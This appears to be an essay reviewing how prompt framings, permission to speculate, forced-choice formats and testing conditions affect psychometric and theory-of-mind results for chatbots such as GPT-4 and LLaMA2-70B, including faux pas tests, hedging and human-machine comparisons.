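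In *The Ethics Engine*, Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) accept that a chatbot's answers shift with the wording far more than a person's do, but deny that it simply becomes whoever the prompt asks for. They argue that if a researcher asks about authority in ten different ways, the average and spread of the answers reveal an underlying tendency, which they call a "psychological center of gravity". But any ten numbers have an average, so their argument also requires the tendency to reappear with new wordings and distinguish one model from another.

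There is now good evidence that some tendencies persist across different wordings and over time. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of a questionnaire that had no sentences in common. One of its two scales covers distress, loss of control and admissions of flaws, and the other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. They gave it to 41 models without saying who was supposed to be answering. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across versions, compared with 0.27 for different scales. The models had answered one set of these items eight months earlier, and the old and new scores correlated at 0.93.

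Much of this default seems to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The researchers compared 67 chatbots with the language models they were made from. In 62 cases the chatbot scored higher on warmth, and the average increase was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the increase may be due to the format, because the original models cannot follow a chat and had to pick a number directly.

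None of this refutes the role-play account. A company can train a character into a model so thoroughly that it appears whenever nobody asks for another one, and Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before that training. The dispute is partly about whether such a character should be called the chatbot's own. It is easier to test whether this default character still affects the answers when the chatbot is playing someone else, and an experimenter can do so without settling the dispute.

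### The same items under different framings

Models differ much less in how much distress they report when they simulate a person. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues compared the quarter of models least willing to claim distress and similar states with the quarter most willing. With no framing, the least willing models' average agreement with the distress items was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they simulated a person, it rose to 0.47. The most willing models' average barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.58, so the difference between the two groups shrank from 0.35 to 0.11.

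Qwen3.5-35B shows how training can produce this pattern. The language model behind it scored 0.47 on the distress scale and agreed with the items about equally whether it answered as itself or as a person. The chatbot made from that model scored 0.08, and its agreement was 0.37 higher when it simulated a person. Training had apparently taught the chatbot to deny having such states itself but left it able to describe them in others. Asking it to answer an anxiety questionnaire "as a human would" therefore bypasses the denial, the most distinctive feature of its default answers.

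The framing also makes models look more alike. In the study of 50 models, Plisiecki and colleagues found that the variance between models on an item was typically 61 percent lower when they simulated a prototypical human than when the prompt did not specify a respondent. The standard deviation was about 37 percent lower. When the models answered as themselves, the variance was 20 percent higher than with no respondent specified.

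The simplest explanation is that the models have learned similar ideas of what people are like but present themselves differently. For "How I dress is important to me", the variance was more than 12 times as large with no framing as under human simulation. Using the human framing to compare chatbots removes more than half of the variance needed for the comparison. The prompts differed in several respects, though, and the word "prototypical" may have encouraged safe, conventional answers, so "Answer as a human would" might reduce the variance less.

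Leaving out the framing gives different results from asking a model to answer as itself. According to Plisiecki and colleagues, the order of the models changed considerably between the two conditions, with correlations of 0.60 for the distress scale and 0.43 for the warmth scale. Random variation explains little of this change, given the correlation of 0.93 over eight months. A paper that reports a chatbot's "default" should therefore give the exact prompt.

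Giving a chatbot a more specific person to imitate does not necessarily make its answers more lifelike. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer 104 items as people described in two sets of prompts. The first set had 150 generic descriptions of four or five sentences each. The second had 1,000 based on real participants in a British survey, with details such as age, sex, occupation, income and number of children.

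With the generic descriptions, GPT-4 reached a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.70, the usual minimum, on all 13 scales. With the details of real people, GPT-3.5 reached it on three scales and GPT-4 on four, and some values were between 0.10 and 0.50. The formula for alpha suggests a reason:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of their total scores. The total varies a lot only if some respondents score high on most items and others score low on most. Knowing that someone is a married electrician of 45 with two children barely helps us predict whether he worries. If the model had little other information, the simulated people would hardly have differed in neuroticism, and alpha would have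 been low.

The answers based on real people also leaned toward desirable traits, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism. The assistant's default traits may appear where the description doesn't specify any, or the model may portray people in general too favorably. Petrov and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers conclude that such answers are poor evidence of underlying traits and doubt that these models could simulate individuals.

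Those models are now old, and later researchers have tried fuller descriptions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave models descriptions of real Lithuanian survey respondents at five levels of detail. In the main condition, the model received everything known about a person except their free-text comments and their answers to the items, along with an instruction not to make its answers more socially desirable. A separate check confirmed that the models used the details they were given, so ignored descriptions could not explain a poor match. The paper concludes that the models' answers were plausible but not valid.

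### From "you" to "a human"

The framing affects the emotional awareness test differently, because the test was designed to be partly about the test taker. In the original version, people write down what they and the other person would feel in each scene, and scorers rate the two parts separately, with up to 80 points for each. When Elyoseph and colleagues replaced "you" with "human", both parts became questions about somebody else.

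ChatGPT scored 72 for the human and 68 for the other character in January 2023, and 79 and 78 in February. When a person takes the test, the first score in each pair reflects awareness of their own feelings. ChatGPT's reflects how well it describes the feelings of an imaginary stranger. Its wording fits that reading. It wrote that the driver who sees someone on the wrong side of a bridge railing "would likely feel concerned", and in February it added that people's feelings vary. The high scores support the claim that ChatGPT can describe other people's emotions, but they don't show that it is aware of any of its own.

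In *The plasticity of ChatGPT's mentalizing abilities*, Hadar-Shoval, Elyoseph and Lvovsky (2023) then told ChatGPT what kind of human to answer as. In April 2023, they had it respond to the same 20 scenes once as a "human with Borderline Personality Disorder", which involves intense and unstable emotions, and once as a "human with Schizoid Personality Disorder", which involves detachment and muted emotions. The score for the main character was 80, the highest possible, with the borderline prompt and 47 with the schizoid prompt. The average for men in the French norms is 49.24.

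ChatGPT had the same ability in each browser tab. Blends of emotion earn the most points, so a fitting description of a detached person earns few. Under this framing, the lower-scoring answer may be the better one. The main character also affected the other person in the scene, who had no diagnosis but scored higher when the main character was borderline than when the main character was schizoid.

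Hadar-Shoval and colleagues see the difference as evidence that ChatGPT can adapt its descriptions to a person's condition, but they warn that it may be repeating stereotypes. They can't rule this out, because they compared the two characters with each other and with clinical theory, and a crude stereotype of a schizoid person would also get a low score. Comparing the descriptions with what patients write in response to the scenes would be a better check.

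Later chatbots have still scored high when the prompt doesn't specify which human to answer as. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024) reports 97 out of 100 for both ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. Other ability tests have set correct answers, so the chatbot doesn't need to have feelings or pretend to have them. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025) reports that six chatbots outperformed the average person on five of these tests.

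### Which human is it?

Experimenters who ask a chatbot for a human's answer usually compare it with norms from a particular group. Elyoseph and colleagues, for instance, used French norms for scenes that didn't specify the human's nationality. If the chatbot answers as a different kind of person, part of the gap between its score and the norms will come from differences between the two groups of people.

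When Xie and colleagues translated their questionnaires from English into seven other languages, scores on 43 of the 112 subscales changed by 5 to 20.2 percent in at least one of those languages. The largest change was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. In Japanese, scores for fear of failure were 7.5 percent higher than in English. This suggests that the chatbots' answers draw partly on what people write in each language. But the researchers used machine translation and checked only a sample by hand, so translation may explain some of the smaller differences.

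A chatbot's answers may also come to resemble those of the person who uses it. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* compared 15 people's results on 40 scales with those of the models they regularly used, and found correlations from 0.442 to 0.881. But most people score higher on certain scales than on others, so the profiles of two strangers would probably correlate too. A model's profile would have to resemble its user's more than the other 14 people's to show that the model had adapted to that user. The models also consistently scored lower than their users on anxiety and depression, and higher on secure attachment and several scales of aggression and hostility.

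The further training that turns a language model into a chatbot may make its answers less like people's. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues cite Binz and colleagues (2026), who found that such training makes language models less human-like. So a researcher who wants realistic human answers may do better with the original language model than with the chatbot, even if the chatbot is fluent and cooperative.

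### Addressing the chatbot as itself

Researchers interested in the default can ask for it directly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* told each model to rate how well a statement "describes you" and added that there were no right or wrong answers. It also presented scenarios and asked which response the model would most likely give. The prompts never mentioned a human. Every model answered every item 30 times, for about 258,000 answers in all.

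Even then, "you" may not refer to the particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct descriptions of what they would do had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.16, when the questions were about AI assistants in general. The models' self-reports may therefore be mostly common knowledge about chatbots, much as their answers under the human framing are common knowledge about people.

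### Where the instruction fits

The human framing suits research on what a chatbot has learned about people. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) describes a project in which Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 preregistered American experiments. The researchers could check the simulated answers against those of the 105,165 people who had taken part. The paper also warns that simulations have significant limits when the prompt only names a social or cultural group. For this kind of work, a prompt should at least specify the population and whether the chatbot is to estimate the average answer or play one member of the group.

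Playing a character is also the right task if people will use that character. A company that sells a simulated patient for training therapists needs to know how the patient answers a depression questionnaire. Its customers have little interest in the underlying chatbot's default answers.

Telling a chatbot to answer as a human would changes what the test measures, which is a problem when the research question is about the chatbot itself, such as how it describes itself, how it differs from another model, or whether an update has changed its manner. In these studies, the experimenter would do better to leave the identity open or address the chatbot as an AI, and to report refusals as results. If a chatbot declines 40 percent of the items on an anxiety questionnaire, the refusals reveal something about its training that a complete set of human-sounding answers would hide.

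Most performance tests don't need the framing, and it makes scores ambiguous on tests where people often make mistakes. If the chatbot objects to items written in the second person, the experimenter can rewrite them about a third person, as Elyoseph and colleagues did, and then make claims only about understanding others.

An experimenter who has already collected answers with the vague wording can still find out roughly what it elicited by giving the same items three more times, once with no framing, once asking how most adults in a named country would answer, and once asking the chatbot to answer as a fully described character. If the original answers match the estimates for the named country on almost every item, for example, they are better evidence of the chatbot's beliefs about that country's adults than of its personality.

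## Telling the chatbot to give no references and to speculate

Experimenters also tell the chatbot to give no references and to speculate, so that it answers each item directly. Without permission to speculate, it may reply that a story doesn't contain enough information, and a manual for scoring people's answers may count that reply as wrong.

### What a ban on references can't remove

"Give no references" could mean not citing books and papers or not looking anything up. A chatbot with web search that takes the first meaning could look up the scoring manual and not cite it. Switching off the search tool prevents searching more reliably than a written instruction, which the chatbot may not follow.

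In either sense, the ban doesn't stop the model from repeating an answer that it memorized in training. The ban can even hide useful evidence that the model has recognized the test, such as a reply that begins by naming it. An experimenter could check for this by running the test a few more times without the ban.

### When the manual counts caution as a mistake

Permission to speculate matters a lot in the faux pas test. In one of its stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test taker says whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, identifies the remark, answers a comprehension question about the story, and then says whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer to the last question is "no" for every story in the test.

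Strachan and colleagues scored only the final question, because it concerns the speaker's state of mind. GPT-4 did considerably worse than people, and GPT-3.5 was almost always wrong on all but one of the stories. Yet both models correctly answered that the remark would hurt the listener. Asked what the speaker knew, they usually replied that the story didn't make it clear. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

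Strictly speaking, the stories do leave this open. One referee, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024), had the same reaction as ChatGPT to another item, which asks whether an uncle knew that a pie was an apple pie. The referee doubted that a test should penalize a noncommittal answer. The researchers replied that people had averaged 78.4 percent on the pie story, the second-lowest figure for any item. They replaced it as their example with the curtain story, on which people averaged 92.2 percent. So the "right" answer is the conclusion most people draw, and about one person in five gets no credit on the pie story.

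People had a different problem when the researchers applied the manual's original rule, which requires all four answers to be right. Some denied that anyone had said something they shouldn't have, because the speaker didn't know any better. These people failed the item even though they had understood the speaker's state of mind.

Strachan and colleagues also tried a more lenient rule for the models, which gave credit for mentioning the speaker's ignorance as one possibility. They report that scores rose only slightly, so in most of the failed answers the models had apparently not suggested the expected explanation at all.

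### Three explanations for GPT-4's answers

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, because the inference depends on social conventions that the story leaves out. It might generate several possibilities but be unable to rank them, like Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive bales of hay. Or it might identify the likeliest possibility but not commit to it because it is too cautious.

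To find out, they reran the test with a new final question: was it more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know? A model that couldn't make the inference should still fail. One that couldn't rank the possibilities should present them as equally plausible. An overcautious model should now succeed, because it could name the more likely possibility without claiming it was true. If a reply was wrong or noncommittal, the researchers then asked for the most likely explanation of the remark.

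GPT-4 chose the right answer every time and never needed the follow-up. GPT-3.5 also improved, but it needed the follow-up on about 3 percent of items and failed to recognize the faux pas on about 9 percent. The researchers concluded that the models had been too cautious, possibly because OpenAI had trained them to avoid making things up. They didn't test whether the training was the cause, which would have required a version of GPT-4 without it.

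Another referee objected that an overcautious model should also fail the hinting test, where the test taker must work out what someone wants from an indirect remark. GPT-4 did better than people on that test. The researchers answer in their paper that the hinting test takes open replies, so the model can write down a possible meaning, whereas on the faux pas question it has to commit to an answer. This is plausible, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

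It is also unclear when GPT-4 made the inference. It had seldom given the expected explanation in the original test, so it may have made the inference only because the new question required it. Strachan and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT models can make such inferences but don't make them spontaneously.

The explanations for the right answers were often poor. The most common kind was circular, for example that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the comment without realizing that Jill had just bought them. The explanation that a speaker who had known would have been more careful was rare.

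### A perfect score from a one-sided answer

LLaMA2-70B was otherwise the weakest of the three models, but it scored higher than people on the original faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one run. Answering "no" to every question would also have earned a perfect score. The reworded test had the same flaw, because the speaker's ignorance was always the more likely explanation.

The researchers therefore wrote three endings for each story, including the one about the school reunion with the former poet. In another story, Jeremy has parked his new, bright green sports car in front of the office. His colleague Sophie arrives and says that the ugliest car she has ever seen is outside, that her alarm clock has broken, or that she would love to go for a ride after work. The insult suggests that she doesn't know whose car it is, the request for a ride suggests that she does, and the remark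 about the alarm clock isn't evidence either way.

Compared with the neutral ending, people and both GPT models chose "didn't know" more often after the insult and "knew" more often after the remark that implied knowledge. LLaMA2-70B also chose "didn't know" more often after the insult, but its answers to the other two endings did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence that it couldn't tell those two endings apart. Its answers to the simpler question of whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have are more informative. The table shows the percentage of responses that reported such a remark.

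| Test taker | Speaker seems not to know | Neutral remark | Speaker seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6 | 19.3 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71.1 | 87.8 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LLaMA2-70B flagged a remark about a broken alarm clock as reliably as it flagged an insult, so its high score on the original test is poor evidence that it understood the stories.

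The control also makes GPT-4's success with the reworded question more convincing, because asking which was more likely did not force it to pick a side. GPT-4 still declined to choose in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral endings, compared with 6 of 90 after a faux pas and 17 of 90 when the speaker seemed to know. It declined most often when the story gave the least evidence, where declining is arguably the best answer. People declined in only 9 percent of their responses to the neutral endings, and GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B never did.

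### Asking for the single most likely answer

For *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in November 2023. They gave the models an adult version of the faux pas test and two other tests of social understanding, in English and German, with ten runs of each. The models had offered several possibilities at once in pilot runs, so the researchers told them in the initial prompt to give a single most likely answer. They report that they also told the models to put themselves in the characters' shoes.

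GPT-4 scored 92 percent on the faux pas test in both languages, close to the 95 percent average for people in an earlier study. When Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4, it scored roughly 60 percent. Holl-Etten and colleagues mention the prompt as one possible reason for the difference.

However, the two percentages measure different things. Strachan and colleagues scored one question per story, while Holl-Etten and colleagues scored six, including who made the remark and how the other person felt. A model could get the question about the speaker's knowledge wrong in every story and still score five out of six, or 83 percent. Holl-Etten and colleagues also used different stories and a later version of GPT-4, and they recorded hedges separately instead of marking hedged answers wrong. They didn't run the test without the instruction, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Their version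 of the test includes ten control stories without a faux pas, but the score covers only stories that contain one, which would favor a model with LLaMA2-70B's bias.

Two raters also recorded whether each answer contained an expression of uncertainty, such as "maybe". The table gives the percentage of answers that did, calculated from the average counts per run. The other test in the table asks why a character in a short story said or did something.

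| Test taker | Faux pas test | Story comprehension test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 30 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5, German | 35 | 50 |
| GPT-4, English | 36 | 30 |
| GPT-4, German | 42 | 27 |
| People | no data | about 6 |

Asking for a single answer evidently didn't stop the models from hedging. But this count includes both "she probably didn't know" and "it is impossible to tell". Only the second fails to give a most likely answer, so an experimenter who wants to know whether the instruction worked should count the two separately.

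Hedging was also largely unrelated to accuracy. On the story comprehension test, GPT-3.5 scored 56 percent in both English and German, although it hedged more than three times as often in German. If the raters had marked every hedged answer wrong, they would probably have reported that it understood the stories much better in English.

### Follow-up questions

Another way to get a definite answer is to ask again when a reply is vague, as psychologists do with people. In the original hinting test, the tester asks further questions if someone's answer is incomplete. Strachan and colleagues left out this step for both people and models.

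Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux (2023), in *Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?*, tested which changes in wording helped ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, on this test. It did poorly with the usual wording. Adding cues that a character was trying to communicate something made no difference, but asking specifically about the character's intentions improved the answers. Holl-Etten and colleagues describe the improvement as a rise from 40–45 percent to 60–80 percent. The first version of the paper, *Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023), concludes that ChatGPT could answer questions about intentions and beliefs but did not regularly mention them without being asked.

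This resembles the faux pas result, but the help was different. The question "Is it more likely that she knew or didn't know?" leaves the test taker to choose between two answers. A direct question about intentions also indicates what kind of answer will earn points. Since the cues about communication hadn't helped, the gain may have come mostly from indicating the kind of answer required.

Brunet-Gouet and colleagues then tested a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, which did better but still scored below the average for healthy people. A month later, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored slightly higher than people on hints without follow-up questions. The items and scoring evidently matter as well as the prompting.

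In the Italian study, *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, ChatGPT often listed three or more emotions, or named states such as fatigue and shock, even after the researchers asked for a more precise answer. GPT-4 got 38 of the 58 stories right, and people averaged 40. Because the researchers scored only the second replies, we can't tell whether the follow-up improved the score. Lists also need their own scoring rule, because a reply of "fear, sadness and anger" has three chances to match the answer key.

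For their reworded faux pas test, Strachan and colleagues gave two points for a correct first answer, one point for a correct answer after the follow-up, and none otherwise. This scoring preserves some information about how much help the model needed. Reporting the first and second answers separately would preserve all of it.

Some stories in the Italian study didn't require a follow-up. In one story from a separate set of 13, a woman tells a boy that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. GPT-3.5 replied that it couldn't determine whether this was true without more details, and lost the point because the scorers expected it to say that she was lying. GPT-4 answered all 13 correctly. Two chatbots available at the same time could therefore differ in whether they needed permission to speculate.

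### Forcing a choice

The strictest way to prevent hedging is to accept only answers from a fixed list. This makes scoring easy, but a model will then answer even when it has no basis for an answer. For example, the referee who wanted more varied faux pas stories asked GPT-4 fifteen times whether someone in "the story" had said something they shouldn't have, without giving it a story, and allowed only "yes" or "no". GPT-4 nearly always said yes.

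Self-report questionnaires raise a further problem because they have no right answers to check a forced choice against. The Political Compass Test, for instance, uses 62 statements to place the test taker on an economic axis and a social one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that most earlier studies using this test had forced models to pick one of its answer options. The models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also changed with the method of forcing, the wording of the statements and the use of an open-ended format.

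Suppose a chatbot says there are good arguments on both sides of a statement about taxes, then chooses "agree" when forced to pick. The forced answer might reveal a leaning that the chatbot kept out of its first reply, or it might equally be a product of the format. If another way of forcing the choice produces "disagree", the format is the better explanation.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the fixed options because its design involves millions of responses, and longer free-text answers would have required too much computation. It acknowledges that fixed options don't capture the full richness of open-ended answers. It also cites Rozado (2024), who found that models' political biases pointed in the same direction across various tests. This finding supports using one such test to compare many conditions, but it answers the objection from Röttger and colleagues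 only if some of those tests allowed free answers. If all of them forced a choice, the forced choice could explain why they agreed.

### How readily newer models guess

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023, and current models still differ enormously in how willing they are to guess. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which tests both what a model knows and whether it recognizes gaps in its knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as

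$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. The rate is close to 100 percent for a model that always guesses and zero for one that always answers "I don't know" instead of guessing.

In November 2026, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 percent at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis's figures from late October were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is also 4 percent at medium effort, so a model's settings can matter. Google's models used to guess far more. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent in late 2025, though Artificial Analysis has since changed the question set.

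A model with a high rate can still know a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the factual questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates suggest that permission to speculate will affect some chatbots more than others. A chatbot that already guesses freely may hardly change, while a more cautious one may answer questions it would otherwise have left open. Without the permission, an experimenter comparing the two could end up ranking them partly by their willingness to guess. The rates don't predict scores on a faux pas test, though, because recalling a fact is different from judging what Lisa knew about the curtains.

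The scoring rule affects whether guessing pays. The faux pas scoring gives no points for "it's unclear" and no points for a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. If it has a probability $q$ of being right, it gains $q$ points on average. Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score, in which each wrong answer cancels out a right one and a refusal costs nothing. The average gain from guessing is then

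$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

which is negative if the guess is more likely to be wrong than right. A cautious policy that is sensible under the net score can look like a lack of social understanding under the faux pas scoring.

### Telling an inference from a guess

A simple model shows why a higher score after permission to speculate is ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot works out what the speaker knew in a share $p$ of the stories and hedges on the rest. With no credit for hedges, its score is $p$. Once the experimenter lets it speculate, it guesses on the rest, choosing "didn't know" with probability $g$. In a test where that is always the right answer, its score becomes

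$$p + (1 - p)g$$

If $p$ is 0.4 and $g$ is 0.8, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.88, although the chatbot understands no more stories than before.

Now add control stories in which the speaker did know. The chatbot gets a share $p$ of these right as well, and on the rest it guesses as before, so it wrongly chooses "didn't know" in a share $(1-p)g$ of them, or 0.48. Subtracting this from the score on the faux pas stories gives

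$$p + (1 - p)g - (1 - p)g = p$$

The guesses cancel out, leaving 0.40. This assumes that the chatbot understands both kinds of story equally well and guesses the same way on both, which will be only roughly true.

If the chatbot had been holding back inferences that it could make, permission to speculate would raise $p$ itself. Suppose it rises to 0.9. The chatbot then chooses "didn't know" in 0.98 of the faux pas stories and only 0.08 of the controls, a difference of 0.90. The guesser scores nearly as high on the faux pas stories, at 0.88, but its difference is only 0.40, so the controls are needed to separate the two clearly.

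A similar subtraction works for the question about inappropriate remarks in the three-ending experiment. With the neutral stories as controls, the difference is 85 percentage points for GPT-4, 64 for people, 29 for GPT-3.5 and zero for LLaMA2-70B, even though all three models scored 100 percent on the faux pas stories.

An experimenter who wants to use the speculation instruction can therefore run both the faux pas stories and the control stories with and without it. If the instruction leads the chatbot to state inferences it had withheld, the difference between its answers to the two kinds of story should grow. If the instruction merely encourages guessing, the chatbot will score higher on the faux pas stories but also make more errors on the controls.

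## Whether people and chatbots are tested under the same conditions

GPT-4 lost points on the faux pas test because it answered cautiously, even though it could work out what the speaker knew. Psychologists would call this a failure of performance rather than competence. When people and a chatbot take a test under different conditions, a difference in their scores may come from the conditions rather than from their abilities.

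### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has just slipped. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) wants researchers to apply the distinction to machines as psychologists apply it to infants and animals. Babies who drop their toys may know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows, the babies looked longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them.

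Adjusting a test to suit the subject can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which is much better evidence about chimpanzees' ability to learn language than their failure to speak.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, because "knowledge" may be the wrong word for what a language model has. Millière and Rathkopf think that people who study language models watch for success without competence, as when a student passes by cheating, but mostly neglect failure despite competence, as when a student fails because they are very nervous.

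### Equal or equivalent conditions

One view is that people and AI systems should get the same test in every respect. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving both the same instructions, examples, response format and tools.

Firestone thinks that equal conditions are sometimes unfair. Psychologists who study how animals learn from rewards give water to rats and money to adults, because a rat has no use for dollars. Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer, with examples from image recognition:

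- Limit the machine as people are limited. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers made the program view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool it also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
- Limit people as the machine is limited. One program labeled a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", but it could only choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
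- Adapt the task to each. People's ability to recognize an object from a small patch of a picture collapses once the patch gets slightly too small, whereas a program's accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. But researchers had picked those patches by testing people. When others picked patches by testing the program, its accuracy collapsed too.

Equal conditions are easier to check than equivalent ones. A researcher has to judge what counts as equivalent, and could keep adjusting the test until the difference between people and chatbots disappears.

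Three of the ten do's and don'ts in Ivanova's *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (2023) concern comparisons with people. Researchers should test people on the same items they give the model, which Kosinski had not done when he compared a model's theory of mind with that of nine-year-olds. They should test people and models under the same conditions, or state and justify any differences. And they should not assume that a model solves a task the way people do just because it gets the same score.

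### The nested sentences

A dispute about grammar shows how much the second of these rules can matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", a clause about a man is inside a sentence about keys. To choose "holds" over "hold", a reader has to connect the verb with "man" and ignore the other nouns.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the right and wrong forms of each verb. When the noun in the nested clause stood next to its verb, as in "the man holds", the largest model made almost no mistakes. But when three words such as "near the cabinets" separated them, and "man" was the only singular noun among the sentence's three nouns, every model got the nested verb wrong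 more often than chance. The researchers concluded that such models fall short in handling nested structure.

In an earlier experiment by Lakretz and other colleagues, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), people had done better than chance. The participants, 61 Italian psychology students, read sentences one word at a time, two words per second, and reported any violation they noticed. Each of the two sessions began with instructions and 40 practice trials. After every sentence, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). GPT-2 got no instructions, practice or feedback.

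In a paper first posted in 2022, Lampinen pointed out this difference and gave a newer model, Chinchilla, help as well, by putting either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes the experiment, which tested versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger version did better than people on almost every structure. Both improved with eight examples.

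Chinchilla might have beaten GPT-2 even without examples, so comparing Chinchilla with and without them is more informative. Ivanova reports that Lampinen ran both conditions and that the examples drastically improved Chinchilla's performance.

One objection is that the examples may have taught Chinchilla the task. This objection is supported by Ivanova's rule that if people do well without training on the spot, a model with human-level ability should too. But these people did have training. Their instructions alone contained more information than the two example sentences, and they also had practice and feedback. Lampinen also argued that people start at chance on the hardest sentences and improve only gradually, though Ivanova calls this claim speculative.

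The reply is convincing as a point about fairness, but it leaves open what Chinchilla learned from the examples. Two sentences seem far too few to teach a model which verbs go with which nouns, so Chinchilla must already have learned most of that. But the examples were structured like the test sentences, and the model may have picked up some of the pattern from them. Examples with a different structure would make the test stricter.

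The comparison was still uneven in other ways. The students read Italian and Chinchilla read English. Each word vanished from the students' screen after a quarter of a second, while the model had the whole beginning of the sentence in its context. The scoring differed too. For people, an error was a violation they failed to report. For GPT-2, it was a higher probability for the wrong verb. Suppose a reader notices a share $d$ of the wrong verbs and otherwise reports that the sentence is fine. The error rate is then

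$$1 - d$$

If the same reader had to choose between two verb forms and guessed whenever unsure, the error rate would be

$$\frac{1 - d}{2}$$

With $d = 0.6$, the reader errs 40 percent of the time on the first task and 20 percent of the time on the second. The scoring may therefore have exaggerated Chinchilla's advantage over people. It can't explain why GPT-2 did worse than people, because it would have favored GPT-2.

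Chinchilla's success also doesn't show that it handles nested sentences as people do. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that current models predict the next word much better than human readers, partly because the models have stronger short-term memory. They recommend that researchers who want to explain human reading build models with more human-like memory, the first of Firestone's three remedies.

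### A difference in how to answer

In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, and concluded that the models tended to say yes and couldn't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the models had answered in their own words, while people had pressed one of two keys. When four models were given the exact prompt that people had seen, three of them no longer tended to say yes. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, but two older models stayed near chance, so the matched format did not simply make the test easy.

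The scoring key was also questionable. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, although 43 percent of the human participants accepted it. Dentella and colleagues attributed people's wrong answers to performance errors, but Hu and colleagues think speakers really differ about such sentences.

One group of researchers prefers not to ask models for judgments about grammar. They paired each sentence with a near-identical one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which one the model gave the higher probability. By this measure the models were almost perfect, except on one construction where people also scored below chance. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) defends asking the models, because their answers can reveal both similarities to people and differences from them. Asking people and models the same question makes the conditions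 equal. Probabilities may be the fairer measure of what a model has learned about grammar, but using them means the model no longer takes the test that people took.

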